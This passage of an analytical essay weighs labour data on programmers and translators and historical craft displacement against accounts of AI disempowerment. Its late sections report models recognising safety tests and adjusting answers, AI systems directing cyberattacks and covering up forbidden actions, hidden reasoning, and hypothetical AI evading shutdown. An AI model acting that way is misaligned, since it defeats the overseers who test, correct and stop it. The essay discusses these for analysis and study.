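The economist James Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, argues that software developer employment is still growing. The United States had a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. Output per developer grew by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9 per cent a year over the previous two decades. Bessen thinks jobs grew anyway because software production rose faster, by about 9.3 per cent a year. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, finds that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher, at about $148,000.

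Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used a monthly household survey to track employment in occupations that rely heavily on programming, which account for about 3.7 per cent of American workers. Before ChatGPT's release, employment in this group grew by nearly 5 per cent a year. It has since grown by about 1 per cent a year, and hardly at all in the industries that employ the most coders.

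Bessen's count of developers rose by about a fifth in a little over three years, far more than Crane and Soto's count of coders, which rose by perhaps 3 per cent. Changing job titles are one likely reason for the gap. Bessen notes that the number of people called "computer programmers" has been falling for decades, so some of the new developers may be doing work that used to go by another name. According to payroll data from ADP Research, part of a large payroll company, the country had fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with either of the other counts, though ADP's customers are not a random sample of employers.

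Current programmers could lose their jobs even if the number of developers reached a record. In Bessen's historical example, machines eliminated most of the labour needed for each yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, but cheaper cloth sold so well that textile employment grew for over a century before demand levelled off. Handloom weavers still lost their livelihoods early in that expansion, because the new jobs mostly went to other people. Higher output per programmer doesn't show whether programmers' jobs are secure either, because it can accompany a rise or a fall in employment.

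### Beginners and experienced workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on who is gaining and losing. It uses ADP's records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appeared in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect, then compares employment in each group before and after ChatGPT's release.

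Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Nothing comparable happened to older workers, and in the most exposed occupations employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent.

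Experienced workers are keeping their jobs, and newcomers bear most of the loss, mainly because employers are hiring fewer young people. Dismissals do not explain the gap. Bottle manufacturers kept taking apprentices because they were cheap, but employers lose that reason if AI now does the routine work that beginners used to do.

The study covers many occupations, but figures for programmers alone point the same way:

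- Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software job listings rose by 15 per cent, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers fell by 20 per cent.
- Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*, the job, reports that advertisements for beginner developers fell by 27 per cent in four years while pay for senior developers jumped.

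*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises a study of individual firms, which found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment in firms that adopted AI. There too, the main cause was slower hiring.

The evidence on pay is less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay had changed by similar amounts in occupations more and less exposed to AI, for both young and older workers. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a programmer's income. Young developers' pay did rise somewhat faster than older developers' pay after ChatGPT's release, though the difference had narrowed by 2026. Firms may simply have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average for young developers.

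Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect workers because AI is better at replacing knowledge that can be written down and taught from textbooks than knowledge learned through practice. Experienced workers did better in occupations that depend more on practice, even after the researchers allowed for education. Young workers did worse in occupations that depend more on textbook knowledge, but that result did not hold after the same adjustment. If the researchers' suggestion is right, knowledge of software and of the employer's business protects a senior programmer more than knowledge of AI does. Beginners have probably had at least as much practice with AI tools as their seniors.

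### How much of this is AI?

The downturn in hiring may have had several other causes. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites two papers which found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the rate rises but before ChatGPT was released. It also notes that AI models could do very little in 2022.

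Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested many of these explanations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates reduced this only to 17.8 points. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising.

The pandemic boom explains more of the decline. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took their relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

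The result barely changes if the researchers leave out computer occupations, so a slump in technology hiring cannot explain the whole pattern. But we can't use that check to work out how much of the programmers' own loss was due to AI, because AI and a technology slump could have hurt them at the same time. A 2022 change in US tax law also made programmers more expensive to employ, because firms could no longer deduct the full cost of software development immediately.

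Crane and Soto's method gets closer to an answer for programmers. They estimated how coder employment would have grown if coders had stayed a constant share of the workforce in each industry. Actual growth after ChatGPT was about 3 percentage points a year lower, so slow growth in the industries that employ coders doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Coders' share of jobs within industries was also falling. However, the same result would appear if firms had hired too many coders or were moving coding work abroad. Actual employment had also already begun to diverge from the estimate during the pandemic.

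Offshoring is especially hard to rule out for programming, because the work is easy to do from anywhere. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank telling and reception work, which suggests that offshoring is not the general explanation.

Education is the most serious difficulty for their study. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from 18 points to 9. In another version of the sample, it fell from 19 points to 6, which was too small to distinguish from chance. They suggest that AI may be good at exactly the knowledge universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Or the pandemic may have damaged students' education, so that employers would have hired fewer of them even without AI.

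The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, at 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the two sources show similar gaps of 21 and 23 points.

The falls were largest in occupations where people mostly asked Claude to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly used it to help with their own work. This pattern favours AI as a cause, since interest rates would not obviously produce it. AI probably explains part of the fall in hiring of beginners, and more of it since 2024 than in 2022 and 2023, when the models were weaker and the other causes stronger. The payroll figures end in June 2026, and coding models have kept improving since.

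### Translators

Translators have had longer to get to know the technology. Neural machine translation, which learns from many existing translations, arrived in 2016, and chatbots that could translate followed in 2022. Few translators could explain how a neural network works, but they know its output well, including the kinds of mistakes that a client who reads only one of the languages would miss.

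For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in November and December 2025. About 2,750 people received an invitation, 499 began the survey and 175 finished it. Nearly half of those who described their careers had worked for more than 20 years, and just over half were freelance. Of those asked about AI in their profession, 44 per cent had mixed feelings, more than a quarter were positive and about a fifth were negative.

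Many reported losing work, and clients often insisted on AI. They also said that their work was shifting from translating to post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft. Bowker and Rodrigues compare their results with earlier surveys elsewhere:

| Survey | Post-editing | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 2025 | Most said their work was shifting towards it | 29% thinking of leaving because of AI, 18% undecided |
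| United Kingdom, published 2025 | 23.5% of work on average, but over half for nearly a fifth of translators | 66% expected to stay at least five years |
| France, 2022 | 57% refused it | 9% considering a change of career, 15% planning to rely less on translation |

The surveys asked different questions, so the figures do not show a trend. They also miss most of the people who had already left.

Figures on income are less complete. The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline* reports on a survey in which just over a third of translators earned less in 2024 than in 2023, just under a third earned more, and the rest earned the same. Only one in three of those who earned less, about 12 per cent of everyone surveyed, blamed AI. Others blamed the loss of a major client or the state of the economy.

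Translators blamed AI more often in a British survey by the Society of Authors in January 2024. Book Business' *Survey Finds Generative AI Proving Major Threat to the Work of Translators* reports that more than a third had lost work to it and more than four in ten had lost income. Surveys like these depend on translators guessing why a client stopped hiring them. A study of one online marketplace measured earnings instead and found that freelance translators' earnings fell by 29.7 per cent after ChatGPT's release, according to a list of evidence compiled by Save the Creators. Translators who find work through such a site may not be typical.

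Employers report a similar decline. *Restoring the Balance*, by the European association of language companies ELIA, says that companies in every size group below €10 million in revenue earned less on average in 2024. Seventy-seven per cent of the companies surveyed attributed the downturn to structural changes, especially the rapid adoption of language technology and new ways of buying translation. The Canadian government's Translation Bureau, a major employer, plans to cut a quarter of its staff by 2030.

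Translators' skill carries over to post-editing, because finding the mistakes requires knowing both languages. But translators are doing worse than the hand compositors' fairly good experience with the Linotype would lead us to expect, probably because many clients will accept a machine's draft with light correction or none. A compositor's employer still needed an operator, since the Linotype could not set a line without one.

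Most translators also have little bargaining power. About half of the translators in the survey reported by The Brussels Times refuse post-editing outright, but a freelancer's refusal has little effect on a client who can find someone else to do the job. In Quebec, translators most often tried to protect themselves by specialising or training, and less often by working together. ITI (2026), the British translators' institute, reports that post-editors with unclear rates and little control over their work had lower wellbeing and were more likely to consider leaving. Those with steady work and fair, open arrangements were more satisfied, which suggests that the terms of the work matter as well as the technology.

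Beginners may be losing their way into this trade too. Trainees used to learn on simple, general texts, which clients now often give to AI. Bowker and Rodrigues found that, among 48 translators in a position to supervise a student, AI had made 23 less willing to do so or unwilling altogether, and 7 more willing. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern among programmers.

### Does skill with AI earn a premium?

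Skill with AI can help someone get hired. Hollingsworth and Forster describe Jack Zemke, a computer science student who had sent out hundreds of applications without success. At a conference he talked about a student project that used AI for search, and a civil engineering firm hired him to be "essentially an evangelist" for AI. A year later he moved to an AI start-up. The engineering firm admitted that it was not up to date with the technology, so his knowledge was scarce there and more valuable than it would have been at a firm where everyone already used AI.

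The demand for AI-related roles suggests that some programmers earn more for their skill with AI, but the pay figures do not separate this skill from experience, and senior developers often have both. Employers also find it hard to tell who has the skill. According to Information Age's *Why developer jobs are growing and nobody can get hired* (2026), AI skills are "easy to claim", and applicants find it harder to demonstrate what they have built.

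Such a premium is unlikely to last once most workers have the skill, because an employer can then find an equally good replacement at the ordinary wage. Translators may already have reached that point. In the survey that The Brussels Times reported, 85 per cent used tools like ChatGPT, so using them hardly sets anyone apart. Better models could also make the skill less valuable by needing less guidance, but they might make expert judgement more valuable by producing more work that someone has to check. It is too early to say which effect will be larger.

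Understanding AI may still help translators keep a strong sense of professional identity, even if it doesn't protect their income or clients. Mao and Zheng (2026) argue in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?* that knowledge of AI and skill in translation both affect whether translators feel that AI has reduced them to a mechanical role.

The people who build AI models come closest to understanding them. Standard employment statistics do not count them separately, so we know less about their jobs and pay than about those of programmers in general. Demand for AI-related roles suggests that they are in a strong position now. But they are also scarce, so we can't tell whether their understanding or their scarcity is protecting them. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use AI to write a growing share of their code. If AI also takes over much of the work of building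 models, the builders could no longer be scarce, even if they still understand the models as well as anyone.

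## Do these cases refute the comprehension account of AI disempowerment?

The cases refute only part of the comprehension account. They show that people can understand a change well and still lose influence because of it, so understanding is not enough to keep influence or win it back. They cannot show that people could keep control of AI systems they did not understand.

The argument against the comprehension account has three premises and a conclusion:

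1. If understanding were sufficient for influence, workers who understood their situation would have kept their influence.
2. Some displaced workers understood their situation.
3. Those workers lost their influence.
4. Therefore, understanding is not sufficient for influence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so what matters is whether they are true.

### Are the premises true?

Someone who believes that understanding protects people probably means that it protects those who can act on it, for example by voting or striking legally. The weavers are a poor test of that belief, because most of them could not vote and the authorities imprisoned strike leaders. New York's newspaper printers are a better test. They lost control of typesetting even though, in the 1960s, they could vote and belonged to a strong, legal union that publishers had to bargain with over new equipment.

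The printers are also the clearest example of workers losing influence and not just income. Handloom weavers had never had much say over Parliament or over which machines manufacturers bought, so they had little such influence to lose. New York's printers could close the city's newspapers in 1962, but by 1974 they could not stop the *Daily News* from publishing. They did win lifetime jobs that year, partly because their leaders saw what was coming and traded the union's consent to automation while it still had value. Their understanding helped them get a secure income, but not a lasting say in how newspapers used computers.

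It is harder to establish that the displaced workers understood their situation. Every trade had some gap in its knowledge, and a defender of the comprehension account could blame the defeat on that gap. One way to check is to ask what the missing knowledge would have gained them:

- If the Scottish weavers who went to court in 1812 had known how little winning would achieve, they might have avoided the strike and the prison sentences that followed. Their pay would have been no higher.
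- If the bottle blowers had foreseen that the Owens machine would make light bottles, they might have accepted a wage cut in 1905 in return for an end to apprenticeships. Barnett's estimate suggests that this could have spared a thousand or more men, but the trade lost about 6,000 skilled jobs.
- If New York's printers had merged with the Newspaper Guild, they might have gained some influence over the new jobs, so this mistake could have mattered more. But many of those jobs had no union at all.

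These are guesses about what might have happened. They suggest that better knowledge would have reduced the harm in each trade but would not have preserved the trade's position. The printers are the most doubtful case.

A defender of the comprehension account could say that workers did not really understand an institution unless they knew how to influence it. That would make the claim that understanding brings influence true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. There may also have been no way for weavers to influence Parliament in 1812, and if so, this definition implies that they could not have understood it.

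Better understanding does not always help a group act together. Stonecutters near the quarries could see that a ban on planed stone would move their work to the cities, so they had good reason to ignore the ban.

The argument therefore refutes the claim that understanding is enough to prevent disempowerment, at least for the level of understanding that real workers could reach with help from union officials, newspapers and lawyers.

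### What follows for each of the four claims?

Policies that rely on disclosure come close to assuming that understanding a system is enough to influence it, though few people would say so outright. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) criticises such proposals for assuming that people who understand the weights a system uses can also change them.

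The UK's AI Security Institute shows that an organization can also understand AI without having power over it. The institute tests leading models before release and publishes findings about their capabilities, so it probably knows more about them than almost anyone outside the companies. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared it with five other ways of governing powerful technology and graded each on six questions, from strong to failing. Rost gave the institute the lowest grade for its power to correct or stop an AI system. As of early 2026, companies gave it access voluntarily, and it could not block a release or make them change a model.

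The claim that influence requires understanding is a different matter, because only groups that kept their influence without understanding could count against it.

Among the craft workers, London's compositors come closest to refuting the account. They felt helpless with computers, yet they kept journalists at the national newspapers from setting their own stories until 1986, years after New York's printers had given way. This suggests that workers can hold out for a while without understanding the machine. But the London compositors knew their contracts and employers very well, so their case doesn't show that anyone can hold out with no understanding at all.

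Regulators may be a better example. Rost points out that "a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding its internal architecture." By early 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and it can recall any that prove unsafe. Rost rates the FDA's power to correct these devices as strong. But FDA reviewers can judge how well most of them perform, which is how they would know when to use that power.

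How much understanding people need therefore depends on what they want to do. Stopping a system may require very little. Rost argues that people need more to challenge a particular decision, or to judge whether the reasons for it are acceptable. To hold someone accountable, a court or committee has to understand what happened and be able to impose a penalty. This pattern rests on one person's ratings of six cases. The best-designed regulators in the sample also tend to oversee less capable AI, so Rost cannot tell whether the regulators' design or the AI's limited capability explains their success, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

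Some researchers make understanding part of what they mean by empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* counts people as disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, it found that fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality. On this definition, accurate beliefs are necessary for full empowerment whatever the historical evidence shows. But the definition deliberately leaves out how much power a person's circumstances allow, so even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation. Wheeler, the bottle blower who accurately described his trade's collapse, would have counted as fairly empowered by this standard, even though he lost nearly everything that matters on the leverage account.

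*Who's in Charge?* also allows that people can lose a skill without losing power. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still get where she wants to go. Losing a skill matters if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. The same is probably true of understanding AI. Most people can do without knowing how a model works inside, but it would be much more dangerous if nobody could tell when it was giving bad advice.

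The cases show little about whether a loss of understanding will be the main cause of AI disempowerment, because hardly any of these workers stopped understanding the machines. Differences in how they fared reveal little about the effect of understanding when nearly all of them had it. With AI, people may normally lack that understanding.

These cases count more directly against the hope that restoring understanding would by itself restore influence. New York's printers retrained on all the new equipment, but this gave publishers no reason to hire more of them. Similarly, suppose a tool showed exactly why an AI model had refused someone a loan. The applicant could use the explanation only if the law or the lender let her challenge the decision. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable to people, but people would need considerable influence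 to get such a rule passed and enforced.

Some people could even lose their leverage if AI were better understood. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argues for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models. He notes that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, which prevents them from using AI models that nobody can explain. If the research succeeded, lenders could use the models and would have less need for the staff who make those decisions now.

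### How is AI different from a loom?

Factory owners and their engineers understood the power loom, so power passed from one group of people to another. With AI, possibly nobody will understand the system that takes over. The comparison is still somewhat useful, because the owners' power came more from owning the machines, being able to hire mechanics, and having laws that generally favored them than from knowing how looms worked. A company that owns an AI system can use it to replace staff in much the same way, even if nobody fully understands it.

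But the objection is right that an owner who cannot hire anyone who understands the system may then lose control of it too, and nothing like that happened in the craft cases. This matters for what Bales calls disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its part in the decisions that shape society. By his definition, humanity would keep its part even if a single human dictator made all the decisions. The craft cases can help us think about how most people might lose their say to a few others, but not about how everyone might lose it to machines.

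Each machine also displaced only one trade or a few related ones. Kulveit and colleagues say that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and people moved into more complex work, whereas AI may eventually outdo people at nearly all mental work.

Wider displacement could make people either weaker or stronger than the weavers were. Other building unions, whose members contractors still needed, helped American stonecutters keep up their wages. If employers needed hardly anyone, workers would have no such allies. But the weavers were a small part of the population, and a displaced majority in a democracy would have far more votes.

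But AI might not displace everyone at once. Drago and Laine expect companies to use it for entry-level work first, then for more senior jobs, and finally for management, a pattern they call pyramid replacement. At first, companies would hire fewer beginners, as American employers of programmers already seem to be doing. Drago and Laine say that obstacles such as regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the process.

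If they are right, displacement by AI might look like a series of craft cases. At each step, the people who still had jobs would have the most leverage, but they might see little reason to risk those jobs for people who had already lost theirs. The quarry stonecutters refused to give up work for the men in the cities, which is not encouraging.

Other work eventually appeared after the earlier machines, which many people see as the best reason not to worry, but the older weavers could not get the new jobs. If AI leaves people with no other work to move into, more of them will be in that position, and the comparison with the weavers will be closer.

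Good early results would not settle the question either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI gradually takes over every task that people do. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. This is only a model, but it shows that pay can rise for a while before a bad outcome.

Most weavers could not vote, so their failure to persuade Parliament shows little about what citizens of a democracy could achieve. But lack of the vote does not explain the American cases, because most bottle blowers and New York printers could vote. Political influence did help some workers whose employer was the government, such as the Kansas printers. But private employers bought most of the machines, and no single trade came near a majority of voters.

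Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes alone would protect people for long, because a state that got its revenue from AI companies and used machines for policing would lose less by ignoring its citizens. This prediction is untested. The closest comparison is with oil states, but many of them were not democracies before they found oil, so they are weak evidence about a country that already had free elections.

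The most important difference between these cases and AI is that a loom has no aims. A weaver who misjudged the power loom could still see what it was doing, and it did not behave differently when someone was watching, whereas AI models sometimes do. Rost cites research in which models recognised safety tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy and adjusted their answers.

Amodei calls the builders' ignorance of their own models "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." He argues that because nobody designs what forms inside a model, the model could learn to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it, and developers cannot reliably predict such behaviour or rule it out. Testing how the model behaves is not enough, because a deceptive model might behave well during the test. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

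Amodei said in the essay that nobody had yet found solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. The evidence of bad behaviour has since become stronger. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who rely on what a model writes may miss more of what it does.

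The best argument for the comprehension account is that if an AI system is hiding its aims, someone has to understand it well enough to notice, however much bargaining power people have. The craft cases have no bearing on this problem.

Even so, it supports only part of the comprehension account. Someone who discovers that a model has dangerous aims still needs the power to stop its owner from using it. Also, Kulveit and colleagues do not think gradual disempowerment requires any AI system to have bad aims. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked while people lost influence because nobody needed their work. Checking models for hidden aims would not prevent that.

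It is also unclear how well researchers will be able to check models for flaws. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers deliberately gave a model a flaw and asked other teams to find it. Several did, some using interpretability tools. Amodei was willing to bet that within five to ten years such tools would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

Nanda is more doubtful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He thinks interpretability is worth pursuing but does not expect current approaches to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. Two leading research teams have also become less ambitious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from trying to reverse-engineer models to more practical problems. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's team has also moved away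 from its long-term aim of fully understanding models and now concentrates more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

### Does the leverage account do any better?

The weavers are a problem for the leverage account too, at least for David Duvenaud's version, in which being needed limits how bad life can get. Their earnings had more than halved by 1820, even though manufacturers clearly still needed them because there were so few power looms. Manufacturers couldn't do without weavers as a group but could easily replace any one weaver with another.

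A supporter of the leverage account could fairly reply that the weavers lost because they had little leverage. But people who worry about AI usually expect workers to lose leverage because machines make them unnecessary, whereas the weavers lost it while employers still depended on them. To have leverage, workers must be needed, and they must also be scarce or able to withhold their work together.

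Similarly, the government needed the heavy taxes that weavers paid, but this did not win most of them a vote. Governments may eventually respond to their dependence on taxpayers, but the weavers needed help sooner.

The leverage account also becomes true by definition if we judge how much leverage workers had by what they won. We need to measure leverage separately, for example by how long an employer can operate without the workers. The dispute at the *Daily News* in May 1974 came close to such a test, and the paper kept publishing.

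By that measure the printers had lost most of their leverage over the paper, yet the lifetime jobs they won two months later kept them well paid into the 1980s. A contract can evidently preserve people's income for years after they lose the leverage they used to win the contract, at least if the courts enforce it and the employer can afford to pay.

The two accounts are especially hard to separate in the Linotype case, because the same skill gave compositors both understanding and leverage. Supporters of either account can cite this case, or Dorothy Vaughan's success at NASA, as evidence.

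To separate the effects of comprehension and leverage, we need cases of workers who had one without the other. New York's printers in the late 1970s understood the new equipment but had little leverage left, and their trade ended. London's compositors knew less about computers but kept control of the keyboard for longer. This comparison favours the leverage account, but it involves only two cities with different laws, employers and unions.

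### Could both losses matter, at different stages?

Sahoo combines the two accounts into a sequence. Institutions begin to treat human judgement as slow and expensive, so they bypass it. People then get less practice at making decisions, and the experts leave. Eventually nobody has the knowledge or standing to challenge what the AI systems decide, although people still vote and hold office. In Sahoo's computer simulation, this becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to challenge decisions and rules that direct attention to serious problems. These numbers come from the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how long the process would really take.

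The craft cases give some support to the early steps. New York's newspapers stopped taking apprentices in the 1960s, so when the last printers retired, their knowledge of the trade went with them. By then, publishers no longer needed the skill. Kulveit and colleagues predict something similar with AI, because they expect people and companies to invest less in skills that they think machines will take over. Employers' reluctance to hire beginning programmers and some translators' reluctance to supervise students could be early signs of this.

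With AI, people may lack understanding before they lose leverage. Weavers understood the power loom from the beginning and lost their leverage later. The people who build AI models do not fully understand them, but companies and governments still need human workers. People therefore have some leverage over AI but limited understanding of how to use that leverage well.

While that leverage lasts, the power to shut down a system could make up for some of the missing understanding. But someone would still need to know when to use that power. Regulators may act too late if they wait for clear proof of danger, and they will soon lose political support if they shut down every suspicious system.

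The power to shut systems down may not last either. In an earlier paper, Rost pointed out that sanctions work only if the system cannot evade them. He compared the system to a Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint for up to six months in an emergency. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. Rost argues that the arrangement worked partly because a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited, so they could punish him for staying on. A much more capable AI system might have no such reason to give up power.

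Even if an AI system never resisted being turned off, turning it off could do too much harm. If hospitals, banks and power stations could not run without it, a regulator that ordered a shutdown would harm the people it was meant to protect. The system, or the company that owned it, would then have leverage over the regulator, much as the printers once had over New York's publishers.

A combined view could explain almost any outcome after the fact, so it is useful only if it predicts which loss will come first. If Sahoo's version is right, we should see institutions stop relying on human judgement while people can still exercise it. If people lose understanding first, we should instead see officials and managers who still have the final say approving decisions they can no longer assess.
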